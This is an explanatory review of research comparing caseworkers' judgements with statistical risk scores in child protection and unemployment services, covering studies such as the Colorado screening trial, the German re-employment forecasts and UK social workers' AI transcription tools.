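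Such mistakes can distort a decision in the opposite direction from double counting. A caseworker who wrongly believes that the score already includes a father's arrests has a reason to give them no further weight, even though they are among the few things she could add to it.

### Reasons given after the decision

Eiermann and colleagues conclude that the teams were rationalising, looking for faults in a score in order to keep a decision they had already made. The one-sided criticism supports this reading, because missing context would also make the scores they agreed with unreliable, yet nobody complained about those. Twice, caseworkers said that a child's death in a family should produce a high score, and one added that if it didn't, the tool had a problem. Caseworkers who judge a score by whether it matches their expectations will learn little from it.

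But a reason that caseworkers give after seeing the score may still be the real one. In one case, a child had been injured in a fight with their mother, and the caseworkers said they would investigate whatever the score was. They had read about the injury in the report before they opened the score. The transcripts could help separate real reasons from excuses, since a fact that someone raised before the score appeared probably helped form the team's view, and one that came up only afterwards is more suspect. Eiermann and colleagues grouped the caseworkers' remarks by theme, so their analysis does not show which reasons were real.

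The researchers also reasoned that if teams stick to their own decisions, there should be no clear relationship between a report's score and whether the team recommended an investigation. They tested this with a logistic regression, which gave the score a weight of −0.02 per point (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They took this as confirmation that the scores did not lead caseworkers to reconsider, except in isolated instances.

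The sample is too small to give much confidence in that. The estimate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point, so going from a score of 1 to 20 could multiply the odds of an investigation by anything from about one sixth to about three.

The regression also doesn't show whether seeing the score changed the teams' decisions. The teams and the model both use the family's history, so the decisions would probably follow the score to some extent even if the teams ignored it, as the decisions of Allegheny's screeners did before that county had a tool. If there were truly no relationship in Douglas County, it would mean that the teams judged families very differently from the model.

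A better measure of influence compares what the team intended just before opening the score with what it did afterwards. By that measure, Eiermann and colleagues found two decisions that a score changed. In the first, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's cuts, which could have come from scratching or abuse, and urged the others to reconsider. In the second, the team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable closing it, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open case to propose combining the report with it.

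In both cases, the score made the team less willing to tolerate doubt, though it supplied no new fact. Using it this way is reasonable, because an ambiguous injury is more likely to be a sign of abuse in a family whose risk was already high. Both changes were towards more intervention.

Two changes out of 207 would be very few, but the right comparison is with the number of reports for which a team could see a score, which Eiermann and colleagues don't give. The tool was new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. The transcripts are good evidence of how these teams argued, but weaker evidence of how often scores change decisions.

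### Why caseworkers leave things out of the file

*We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) explains why it is difficult to record more of what caseworkers know for models to use. The researchers spent four weeks, spread over seven months in 2018 and 2019, observing and interviewing seven caseworkers at a job centre in the Copenhagen region. The municipality wanted to predict long-term unemployment, and other members of the same research project were trying to build the model. The caseworkers could explain their reasons in detail, but a study of seven people in one office can't show how common those reasons are elsewhere.

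The caseworkers had to place each person on cash benefits in one of two main categories. "Ready to work" meant the person could take a full-time job within three months, and "ready for activation measures" meant they first needed help such as training. Many people fitted neither, so the caseworkers added their own words. They called someone in the second group "light" if the person might manage a part-time job and "heavy" if medical conditions or behaviour made work unrealistic. These labels affected what people were offered. For example, one caseworker who ran a course on job skills invited only "the best" people in the second group.

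None of these labels went into the file. Some of what caseworkers know is tacit, meaning they can act on it but can't fully put it into words. But the Danish caseworkers also chose to leave out much that they could easily have typed, such as "heavy" and "he smells of alcohol".

One obstacle was the form, which had two categories. Moving someone into the second required documents such as medical records, which could take longer to arrive than the caseworker could wait. Some people refused a medical examination or didn't turn up for one. One man had not worked for eight years, but his caseworker could not move him out of the "ready to work" group without the paperwork. A model trained on the register would count him as someone who could start a job within three months. The developers also found that the most common recorded reason for leaving a category was "other" or a move to a different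 category, so the records often didn't show whether someone had found a job.

The caseworkers also worried about hurting clients, who have a right to read their files and could find that an official had called them "heavy". Labels can also outlast the behaviour that prompted them. One caseworker took over a client whom a colleague had described as aggressive and found that he was not aggressive at all. She could easily dismiss the label because her colleague had only used it in conversation.

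An honest record can also expose the caseworker. The law required Lene, as Petersen and colleagues call her, to apply for two jobs a week. Her caseworker let her send two applications in two weeks, thinking that getting up in the morning was already hard for her and that a cut in benefits would make her snap. An accurate note of this would be evidence that the caseworker had broken the rule. Several caseworkers also doubted that anyone should predict a person's future, and it suited them that the software lacked the information to do so.

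### Records that serve another purpose

Caseworkers sometimes choose an answer on a form because of its consequences. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* draws on 55 meetings and 20 interviews at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest that serves about 1,300 children. The agency uses a form called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), on which caseworkers rate a foster child's behaviour over the past 30 days. The form was designed to help plan the child's care, but the state later began using it to set payments to foster parents as well, with higher payments for children with greater needs.

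Seventeen of the 20 interviewees recognised CANS as the "rate-setting tool". When foster parents thought a payment was too low, caseworkers raised the child's ratings until the formula produced a higher payment. Their motive was defensible, because a child can suffer badly if a foster placement breaks down. Since caseworkers repeat the ratings every six months, foster parents who help a child to recover may face a pay cut unless the form still shows the child as troubled. Caseworkers are also supposed to interview teachers and others who know the child, but because their caseloads are high, they often speak only to the foster parents, who benefit from a high rating.

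The predictions of a model that used these ratings as a measure of mental health would therefore partly reflect negotiations over pay. The agency's managers seem to have understood this danger. They refused to create a single index for another assessment, which teams use to discuss how a child is coping with trauma, because staff are more likely to manipulate a measure tied to one number.

The form also misses things that staff consider decisive. A supervisor gave the example of a foster parent's empathy, which is sometimes all a child needs but isn't recorded on the form. Most interviewees disliked the tool, so they may have overstated what it missed. Foster parents' pay came up in 11 of the 15 planning meetings the researchers attended, which gives the interviewees' account some independent support.

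Caseworkers also depend on what people choose to tell them. A parent who fears losing a child has a reason not to mention a relapse, and a jobseeker who expects a sanction has a reason to hide that he has stopped applying. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* cites design workshops with families and front-line workers which found that child welfare algorithms increased distrust. How much people hold back is hard to measure, because the missing facts aren't in any file. But a mother may tell a caseworker she trusts something she would not say to one filling in a risk form.

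A truthful record can be out of date by the time someone uses it. In one Douglas County report, the parents had been sober for two weeks. A caseworker can phone to ask whether they still are, but a form completed every six months could miss both a relapse and a recovery.

### Using case notes as data

Case notes record more about a case than forms do, and agencies have years of them. *Rethinking “Risk” in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) used software to find patterns in the notes of child welfare workers at a Midwestern agency. It argues that risk models give an incomplete and biased picture because they rely on easily counted characteristics of individual clients, while the notes reveal deeper, systemic sources of risk. One such source would be a shortage of suitable foster homes, which the agency faced and which can put a child in the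 wrong placement even when the family's own risk has been estimated well.

Turning caseworkers' notes into inputs for a score is harder than finding themes in them. The simplest method counts words, so it treats "mother denies drinking" much like "mother was drinking". Newer language models can usually distinguish the two, but they cannot correct for the circumstances in which a caseworker wrote the note.

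Suppose a caseworker decides on Monday to remove a child from home and writes up the evidence on Tuesday. Her note will emphasise the facts that support removal, because a supervisor and perhaps a judge will read it. A model trained on such notes can predict removals very accurately by detecting that the caseworker has already decided. It would be much less useful when the first call comes in, before anyone has written that note. Developers can exclude everything written after the decision they want to support, but someone may already have been building a case in the earlier notes.

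The agency may also have hundreds of pages of notes on a family it has visited for years and none on another family with the same problems. If a file doesn't mention violence, there may have been none, or nobody may have visited. Analysing the notes also can't recover what the Danish caseworkers refused to write down.

### AI transcription in social work

Transcription software records the conversation itself and turns it into text, which a language model then summarises or uses to draft an official document. Parker's *Transcribing trust* (2025) describes how these tools spread through the British public sector during 2025. They include Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, which the UK government's AI team developed for local authorities. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the advocacy charity CARE's account of research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 85 local authorities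 use such tools in social care.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for social care. The institute published its findings in February 2026.

Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that many of the social workers were enthusiastic. They said they spent less time on administration, had a better work-life balance and built better relationships with the people they supported. The time savings are the workers' own estimates. Whether clients benefit also depends on how managers use the time, which could go to longer visits or larger caseloads.

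*Transcribing trust*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan for the study, included the question of whether social workers had adapted their care work to the tools. The reported improvement in relationships suggests one change for the better, since a social worker who isn't taking notes could pay more attention to the person in front of her. There could also be changes for the worse. A social worker who knows that the software captures only speech might ask a mother to say aloud what a nod had already made clear, or might comment on the state of the kitchen just for the recording. The interviewees were all staff, so their answers can't show how these conversations felt to the social workers' clients.

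Language models sometimes hallucinate statements that nobody made. CARE writes that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in some official records. A social worker's account can establish that such an error happened, but 39 interviews can't show how often these errors happen or how many survive checking. Measuring that would require comparing a large sample of recordings with the documents that social workers approved.

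Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. If a mother says she's "fine now, mostly" and the summary reads "she is fine", a reader has no reason to question it. The software also can't record what nobody said, such as a smell of alcohol or a child's glance at a parent before answering.

Councils rely on social workers to catch these errors. *Scribe and Prejudice*, a Probation Institute notice quoting the Ada Lovelace Institute's report, says that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*, the Ada Lovelace Institute also found councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

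Checking also uses up some of the time that the software saves. Suppose a social worker needs an hour to write up a 45-minute visit by hand. If she listens to the whole recording while checking the draft, she saves 15 minutes. If she skims the draft for five minutes, she saves 55, but she will find only the errors that conflict with what she remembers, which may not be much after four more visits that day.

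Carers strongly prefer that social workers check AI-generated summaries. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. According to slides published by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, each carer read one of three versions of a story about someone called Alex. The social worker took notes by hand, used Magic Notes and checked the summary, or used Magic Notes without checking it. The carers then judged, for example, whether Alex could express themselves and whether the process treated Alex as a person. They were fairly content with the software if the social worker checked the summary, and they strongly disliked the unchecked version. Because the case was imagined, the experiment doesn't show whether real clients would say less with a recorder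 running. Carers who read the checked version could also take it for granted that the check happened.

### The case for writing it down

More complete records would still lose part of what caseworkers mean. When the Danish colleagues called someone "heavy", they could be asking the next caseworker to be patient and not expect two job applications a week. In a database, the same word might put the person at the bottom of a list for training. Talk is also easy to revise. A caseworker who thinks a man is lazy on Monday can change her mind on Thursday without correcting a file or explaining the change to anyone.

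But people can't challenge a judgement they don't know about. The man with a reputation for aggression was lucky that his new caseworker made up her own mind. Another might have arranged for a guard to be nearby, and he would never have known why. Jobseekers who missed the skills course because their caseworker didn't think they were among "the best" wouldn't have known why either. The caseworkers said they kept these labels out partly because clients have a right to read their files, but reading the file is how a client finds out that an official is wrong about them.

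Secrecy also hides unequal treatment. A jobseeker in Lene's position with a stricter caseworker could lose benefits despite sending as many applications as Lene did. If neither caseworker writes down the reasons, no supervisor can compare the two decisions. Researchers also can't test whether the caseworkers' judgements predict outcomes better than the records do, because the test that Alur and colleagues propose requires written judgements.

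The argument for recording a judgement is strongest when it affects what someone receives or has to do. It is weaker for a passing impression that a caseworker uses only to decide how to begin a conversation. If a record is needed, a dated observation is fairer than a label. "Smelled of alcohol on 3 March, said he had come from a funeral" gives the man something to dispute and lets later readers see how old the information is. Such a note takes longer to write than "heavy". It also would not help Lene, because her caseworker could safely write down their arrangement only if the law allowed caseworkers to set the number of applications themselves.

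## Caseworkers' predictions compared with statistical models

Germany's employment agencies expect caseworkers to record whether they think each new client will find a job within six months. Researchers can later compare these predictions, and a statistical model's predictions for the same people, with what happened. They can then see whether the caseworkers or the model were right more often, and whether combining the two predictions is more accurate than using either alone.

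A caseworker can be less accurate than a model overall and still have useful information that the model lacks. Suppose the model is right about 70 of 100 jobseekers and the caseworker about 60. For 40 of the 100, the model does no better than chance and gets 20 right, but the caseworker gets 30 right because she knows which of them are already talking to employers. An agency that relied on her for those 40 and on the model for the other 60 would be right about 80 people. Alur and colleagues' test for outside information is meant to detect this kind of contribution.

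### 1,158 German jobseekers

In *Predicting Re-Employment* (2023), van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues compared three predictions for 1,158 people over 25 who became unemployed in five German regions between August 2012 and January 2013. Caseworkers normally made their yes-or-no forecast at the first meeting, which lasted about 50 minutes on average. An independent survey company phoned the jobseekers four to six weeks after they became unemployed and asked them to estimate, as a percentage, their chance of getting a job in the next six months.

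The third prediction came from a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they earned more than a certain amount last year, and each uses a different random part of the data. The researchers trained the forest on 29,130 people who had become unemployed in the same regions a year earlier, using their age, sex, education, last job and up to seven years of employment and benefit records. They counted any probability above 50 percent, from the forest or from a jobseeker, as a prediction that the person would find work.

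About 53 percent of the jobseekers found work, so predicting success for everyone would have been right about 53 percent of the time. The last two columns below follow from the researchers' regression results.

| Source of the prediction | Share predicted to find work | Correct overall | Correct among those who found work | Correct among those who did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobseekers | 80% | 63.0% | 90% | 32% |
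| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% | 62% | 57% |
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% | 80% | 47% |

Van den Berg and colleagues report that none of the gaps in overall accuracy is statistically significant, but the caseworkers were probably less accurate than the forest. The two disagreed about roughly 460 jobseekers, about 40 percent of the total. The forest was right in about 260 of these cases and the caseworkers in about 200. If the two were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers' intervals are wider than this calculation implies, partly because they also allow for chance variation in how the forest was trained. The jobseekers' own predictions were correct in about 20 fewer cases than the forest's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

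The caseworkers were the best at identifying who would stay unemployed, which is what an agency most needs to know if it wants to offer help early. But they did this by predicting continued unemployment more often. When the researchers raised the forest's threshold until it matched the caseworkers by identifying 57 percent of those who stayed unemployed, it correctly predicted 72 percent of those who found work, compared with the caseworkers' 62 percent.

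### What each prediction added

The researchers combined the predictions in regressions to test whether each added information the others lacked. They compared the R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. The forest's yes-or-no prediction alone had an R² of 0.084. Adding the caseworker's forecast raised it to 0.102, and adding the jobseeker's answer instead raised it to 0.130. With all three, the R² was 0.140.

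The jobseekers' own reports added more than twice as much as the caseworkers' forecasts. According to the abstract of a later version, *Predicting Re‑Employment* (2024), caseworkers' assessments also contain information the algorithm missed, but only "to a lesser extent". Once the jobseeker's answer was in the regression, the caseworker's forecast added only 0.010, probably because much of what the caseworker knew came from the jobseeker.

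The comparison is a little unfair to caseworkers, because they could only forecast yes or no. A caseworker who thought a client had a 55 percent chance would have recorded the same answer as one who was almost certain. Rounding probabilities to yes or no cut the forest's R² from 0.134 to 0.084 and the jobseekers' from 0.093 to 0.076, so the caseworkers' 0.036 might have been higher if the agency had asked them for percentages. However, adding the caseworkers' forecasts to the full probabilities from the other two sources raised the R² only from 0.174 to 0.178.

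The regression with all three yes-or-no predictions also shows how information can be real and still change no decision. It estimates the chance of finding work as

11.9% + 23.7% (if the forest predicts work) + 25.1% (if the jobseeker does) + 10.1% (if the caseworker does).

If the forest and the jobseeker both predict work, the chance of finding it is 70.8 percent when the caseworker agrees and 60.7 percent when she doesn't. If only one of them predicts work, the chance is at most 47.1 percent, even when the caseworker agrees. So at a threshold of 50 percent, the caseworker's forecast never changes the prediction, and the rule is to predict work only if the forest and the jobseeker both do. This rule was right 66.2 percent of the time, although the researchers had too few people to test it on a separate group. But if an agency offered help to everyone with less than a 65 percent chance,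 the caseworker's forecast would decide who got help among the people for whom the forest and the jobseeker both predicted work.

Collecting more records would not have been a substitute for the jobseekers' answers. The researchers added monthly employment histories going back 25 years, which gave them more than 1,800 variables, but the predictions improved little after roughly the first 100, and less than they did from adding a single survey question.

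The jobseekers' answers were useful for ranking them, but an agency that took the percentages literally would expect far too many to find work. Nearly half of the jobseekers said they were 100 percent sure of finding a job, but only 66 percent of that group found one. Of those who said 50 percent, 29 percent did.

### Why the jobseekers may have done better

The jobseekers had an advantage in timing. They gave their estimates after a month or more of looking for work, by which point some had interviews lined up and others had heard nothing. Many caseworkers made their forecasts around the day the person became unemployed. Some forecasts were up to a year old, but their age doesn't seem to explain the caseworkers' results, since accuracy fell slightly when the researchers excluded forecasts more than six weeks old.

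The jobseekers also had no reason to distort their answers, because the interviewers promised confidentiality and the answers could not affect their benefits or their chance of a training place. Van den Berg and colleagues recommend that agencies routinely collect such estimates through someone other than the caseworker, and eventually feed them into the algorithm. Using a different interviewer may not keep the answers honest, because a jobseeker who wants a training course and knows that a pessimistic estimate would improve her chances has the same reason to give one whoever asks.

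The forest's advantage was largest among men, people over 43 and those with vocational education. For women, younger people and those with a more general education, the jobseekers' own predictions were about as accurate as the forest's or better. Caseworkers' predictions were the least accurate in every group, by the widest margin among people with a general education. These comparisons split an already modest sample, so the differences need further study and are not a basis for treating men and women differently.

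The researchers could only imperfectly predict the caseworkers' forecasts from the administrative records, and they take this as a sign that caseworkers use unrecorded information. But inconsistent caseworkers would produce the same result. The gain in R² is better evidence that caseworkers use such information, because inconsistency alone wouldn't help to predict who found work.

### Counsellors in Flanders

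A study from Flanders, Belgium, is more favourable to the officials. In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) compared jobseekers who were selected for counselling by an algorithm using risk scores, selected by a counsellor, or selected by themselves. The study's replication files cover 2020 to 2023. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people in the sample. Counsellors appeared to have valuable private information about jobseekers' chances of finding work that the risk score did not capture.

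The logic of Alur and colleagues' test applies here too. Suppose counsellors choose 100 of 200 jobseekers with identical scores. If 30 of those chosen and 50 of the others find work within six months, the counsellors' choices contain information about who will find work that is missing from the score.

Counselling complicates this because it can change how soon people find work. If it helped the chosen group, fewer than 30 would have found jobs without it, and the counsellors' judgement was even better than it looks. If its appointments and courses took time that people could have spent applying for jobs, the gap could appear even if the counsellors could not tell who would find work. Telling these possibilities apart requires an estimate of counselling's effect. An earlier abstract of the Flemish study, in the American Economic Association's *Job Search and Long-Term Unemployment* (2024),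 describes a plan to estimate it from the variation that the algorithm introduced in who received counselling.

The Flemish counsellors were choosing whom to spend time on, while the German caseworkers were filling in a category at a first meeting. People may use more of what they know when a choice affects their own working week. This is a guess, and the two studies differ in too many other ways to test it.

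### How much anyone could have predicted

Even the best combination in the German study was wrong about a third of the time. Some of that error may be impossible to remove. Suppose half of a group of jobseekers each have a 70 percent chance of finding work and the other half each have a 30 percent chance. A model that estimated every person's chance exactly would still predict only 70 percent of outcomes correctly, with an R² of 0.16.

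The best-known attempt to find the limit of how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams of researchers survey data on 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did nearly as well.

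Those scores are dated. The teams built their models in 2017 and could fit them on only about half of the families, whereas the German forest model kept improving until it had some 15,000 people to learn from. Later work with population registers has used much more data. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives*, trained a network similar to a language model on day-by-day Danish records and predicted early death better than existing methods did. Mueller and Spinnewijn (2025), in *The nature of long-term unemployment*, used detailed Swedish registers and found that the risk of long-term unemployment differs substantially from person to person, so there are differences for a model to detect.

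A model can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the people an employment service exists to help. Kuikka's *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment* found that flexible models improved on logistic regression in Finnish register data, but their accuracy came mainly from people who had jobs, and they got most of the unemployed wrong.

Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the Fragile Families households and interviewed them at length, which they report in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They combined the interviews with a way of splitting a model's average squared error into two parts:

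average squared error = variation among people with the same data + error in the model's estimate for those people.

For jobseekers with a 70 percent chance of the predicted outcome, the variation among them contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the expected squared error. If the model estimates their chance at 60 percent, that adds only 0.1², or 0.01. A better algorithm can reduce the 0.01 but not the 0.21, which falls only if someone adds information that distinguishes these jobseekers from one another.

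The interviews suggested two reasons such facts were missing. Some events that shaped a teenager's life happened after the last survey, at age nine, so no question in it could have revealed them. Other facts already existed, but the survey had left them out or measured them too crudely. A caseworker who talks to the family could learn these. She has no more information than the model about an illness or a redundancy three years away, although she may hear about it sooner when it happens.

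### When the outcome is missing

Employment registers record a new job regardless of what the caseworker predicted. Child protection has no equivalent record, because the county can observe whether an investigation leads to a child's removal only if it investigates. This is known as the selective labels problem, in which the decision being studied determines which outcomes can be observed.

A comparison that uses only investigated reports can miss what screeners know. Suppose 100 reports have the same high score. The screener closes 30 of them because she has learned that relatives have already taken the children in, and investigates the other 70, of which 35 lead to a removal. A model trained on the investigated reports would estimate a 50 percent risk of removal for all 100. It would look accurate when tested on investigated reports, and no outcomes would show that the screener was right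 about the other 30.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues propose a partial remedy in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method relies on some decision-makers acting more often than others. Suppose one screener investigates 60 of every 100 reports, a colleague investigates 40, and reports are assigned to them at random. The researcher takes the first screener's 60 investigations, whose outcomes are known, and drops the 20 with the lowest scores. If the remaining 40 led to eight removals and the colleague's 40 led to six, the score improved on the colleague's choices, at least at finding cases that end in removal. The method fails if the two screeners receive different kinds of reports, and it can't test the score on reports that even the first screener would close.

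Older child protection studies mostly compared risk assessment forms with each other. Baird and Wagner (2000), for example, compared an actuarial form, whose items and weights were derived from past cases, with two consensus forms, whose items experts had agreed on. The actuarial form was better at separating high-risk from low-risk families. Caseworkers filled in all three forms, so the comparison doesn't measure what they knew beyond the forms.

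### When the outcome stands in for need

A caseworker's forecasts can also appear less accurate than a model's because she was predicting a different outcome from the one measured. The German researchers counted someone as re-employed if they started any job subject to social security contributions. This measure included clients who lost a new job after a week but excluded those who became self-employed or moved abroad. The Flemish model used a stricter target, which *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services* gives as work within six months lasting at least 28 days. When van den Berg and colleagues switched their own measure to having a job exactly six months after the interview, the results barely changed, except that the forest that included the caseworkers' forecasts became the most accurate.

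No version of the target measures whether the job suits the person or whether they needed help to get it. The three economists who studied Flanders are now working with two colleagues on a paper that Ernst lists as "Risk or Responsiveness?".

German caseworkers' forecasts may have combined a client's risk of staying unemployed with the expected effect of help. The agency's categories allowed a caseworker to predict work within six months, assuming that someone would first strengthen the client's motivation. If that help never came and the client stayed unemployed, the comparison counted the forecast as wrong, even though the caseworker had not predicted that the client would find work without help.

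## Randomised trials in child protection screening

Comparing forecasts shows whether caseworkers or a model predict more accurately, but not whether children are safer when caseworkers can see the model's score, because caseworkers may ignore a useful score or misread it. A randomised trial tests this by showing caseworkers the score for randomly chosen families and withholding it for the rest. The two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from access to the score.

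*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports the most detailed trial of this kind in child protection. They found that children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when caseworkers could see a score, even though the caseworkers did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards families with high scores. Grimon and Mills have revised the paper several times, and the February 2026 version reports smaller effects than the January 2025 version.

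### How the trial worked

The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, which investigates about 30 percent of the reports its teams discuss. Three or four teams of about six caseworkers met each weekday morning to go through the latest reports. One member looked up the family's records while another typed notes into a shared document.

From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly assigned each mother to a group with a score or one without, and her children stayed in her group no matter how many times they were reported. This mattered because the average child was the subject of about two reports during the trial. The analysis covers 4,681 children from 2,832 reports.

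The score ran from 1 to 20, like Allegheny's. A score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance. The developers fitted the model to about 500,000 records from across the state. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Caseworkers could look up nearly all of its inputs themselves, so the score summarised the records and gave them hardly any new facts.

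Teams read the new allegation aloud, opened the score, and then talked until everyone agreed on a decision. For families in the control group, the screen showed no score. Managers encouraged teams to look at the tool but did not check whether they did. When a score was available, teams recorded it in their notes in 73 percent of cases, and some may have looked at it without writing it down.

The caseworkers' training included two examples of when to set the score aside. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may have a high score, but the county should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

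### Effects on children and on decisions

Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital and emergency room records. They combined six counts into a harm index: urgent visits, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or other substances, diagnosed maltreatment, and deliberate injuries. They excluded the first 30 days after a report, when an investigation might itself lead to a medical check.

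The table shows the effects of access to the score. The first two intervals come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its standard errors.

| Outcome | Level without the score | Effect of access | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | −0.091 to −0.009 |
| Injury visits per 100 children | about 16 | −3.4 | −6.5 to −0.3 |
| Children investigated | about 30% | +0.1 points | −3.4 to +3.6 |
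| Children reported again | 61% | −1.8 points | −5.1 to +1.5 |
| Children removed from home | 3.5% | +0.3 points | −0.9 to +1.5 |
| Children with any later hospital visit | 41% | −0.5 points | −3.3 to +2.3 |

The 21 percent fall in injury visits has a p-value of 0.068. If the score made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. A 95 percent interval would run from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The evidence for an effect on the harm index is slightly stronger, with a p-value of 0.046. That effect is about a tenth the size of the gap between children who go into foster care and children who don't.

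These averages cover all children whose teams could have looked at a score. If the score helped only when a team wrote it down, the effect for children whose teams did so was about −0.069 standard deviations.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of badly affected children. Grimon and Mills estimate that access to the score prevented two thirds of the cases in the worst 1 percent on the harm index. The share of children with any hospital visit barely changed. When they rebuilt the index to record whether a child had each kind of visit rather than how many, the effect was −0.038 with a standard error of 0.032, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

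The investigation rate did not rise at any score level, even the highest. If caseworkers had followed the tool, they would have investigated more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of the lowest. Any gain must therefore have come from caseworkers choosing differently among families with similar scores.

### What happened to the children whose reports were closed

To find out whether the teams chose better, Grimon and Mills looked at the families the teams did not investigate. These families usually had no further contact with the county, and many never learned that anyone had reported them. Their children's later injuries therefore show how much danger the teams had not acted on.

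Suppose teams with a score and teams without one each receive reports on 100 children, 20 of whom would be injured if nobody visited. Each group of teams investigates 30 children and closes the reports on the other 70. The teams without a score investigate 6 of the 20 endangered children, leaving 14 among the 70, or 20 percent. The teams with a score investigate 10, leaving 10 among the 70, or 14 percent. Nobody helps the children in either group of 70, so the injury rate can be lower only because the teams with a score picked out more of the endangered children.

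In the trial, when teams had access to the score, the harm index was 0.060 standard deviations lower among children whose reports they closed. The standard error was 0.033, so the p-value is about 0.07.

This reasoning holds only if the two groups of teams closed about the same share of reports, which they did. If one group had investigated many more families, the children whose reports it closed would have been safer even without better choices. The reasoning also requires that closed families received no extra help because of the score. Some got a friendly visit or an offer of voluntary services, but Grimon and Mills found little sign that the score changed how often this happened. However, families were often reported again after a report was closed, and a team with access to the score would also have handled the next report. When Grimon and Mills restricted the comparison to children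 whom no team ever investigated, the result was similar but less precise.

The investigations provide some independent support. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited in the control group and on about 11 percent in the group with a score. But among children who scored 16 or more, those investigated without the tool had suffered less recent harm, by 0.24 standard deviations, than those whose reports the teams closed. With the tool, the two were about equal. The teams could not have selected children on this measure directly, because they did not have the children's medical records. Even so, "better targeting" here mainly means that the tool removed a tendency to investigate the children who had suffered less harm.

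Better choices about which reports to investigate also protect children only if investigations protect them. If children with closed reports were safer by 0.060 standard deviations, and they made up 70 percent of the total, the investigated 30 percent must have been in more danger by about 0.14 before any investigation. Yet for harm to fall by 0.050 overall, the investigated children must have ended up better off than those in the control group by about 0.03. Investigations in the group with a score would therefore have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child, a third of the foster care gap. That is a large effect for a visit and whatever services follow it, though the estimates are imprecise enough to allow a smaller one.

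### Why a summary of old records might help

Grimon and Mills propose that the score changed what the teams paid attention to. A team that has the family's history summarised in one number can spend less effort piecing it together and more on the new allegation, which the model does not use. The team may also ask what has changed since the earlier reports, because a high score based on them may overstate the risk if the dangerous parent has moved out.

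Discussions probably changed when a score was available, but only slightly, judging by the notes that teams typed during their meetings. Grimon and Mills found that the share of discussions mentioning siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59.2 percent (p = 0.059). The share using words about time, such as "new", "current", "prior" and "history", rose by 4.3 points from 65.1 percent (p = 0.039). They also used software to sort the notes into 131 topics and predict from the topics whether a score had been available. The predictions had an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than chance.

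The word counts can't establish the claims the proposal depends on. The list of time words mixes terms for the past and the present, so a team would count as paying more attention to time whether it talked more about old reports or about last night's. Extra mentions of "kids" could come from reading out a score for each child. The notes also vary greatly in detail, and what someone typed may differ from what persuaded the team.

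The kinds of case in which the score helped are better evidence that the tool frees attention. If it does, it should help most in complicated cases. Harm fell by 0.31 standard deviations among children who had been to hospital in the previous six months for a reason that can indicate maltreatment, and it did not fall among other children. It also fell mainly in cases where the notes contained words such as "unclear" or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The tool could have changed which discussions were long or uncertain, but Grimon and Mills found no such change, and the comparison by earlier hospital visits avoids this problem.

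This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of stopping to look at one. Seeing any number on the screen might prompt a team to think about the family's history, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also raise the possibility that teams chose families whom a visit could help, who may not be those at highest risk.

### Would the score have done better alone?

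The trial had no group in which the score decided by itself, because state law requires some investigations and rules out others. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened under a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They took the children in the control group and compared the rule's choice for each child with the team's:

| Team's actual decision | Rule's decision | Outcome used for the rule |
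| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | Investigate | What happened |
| Close | Close | What happened |
| Investigate | Close | What happened, on the assumption that closing would have done no harm |
| Close | Investigate | What happened, minus an assumed benefit from investigating |

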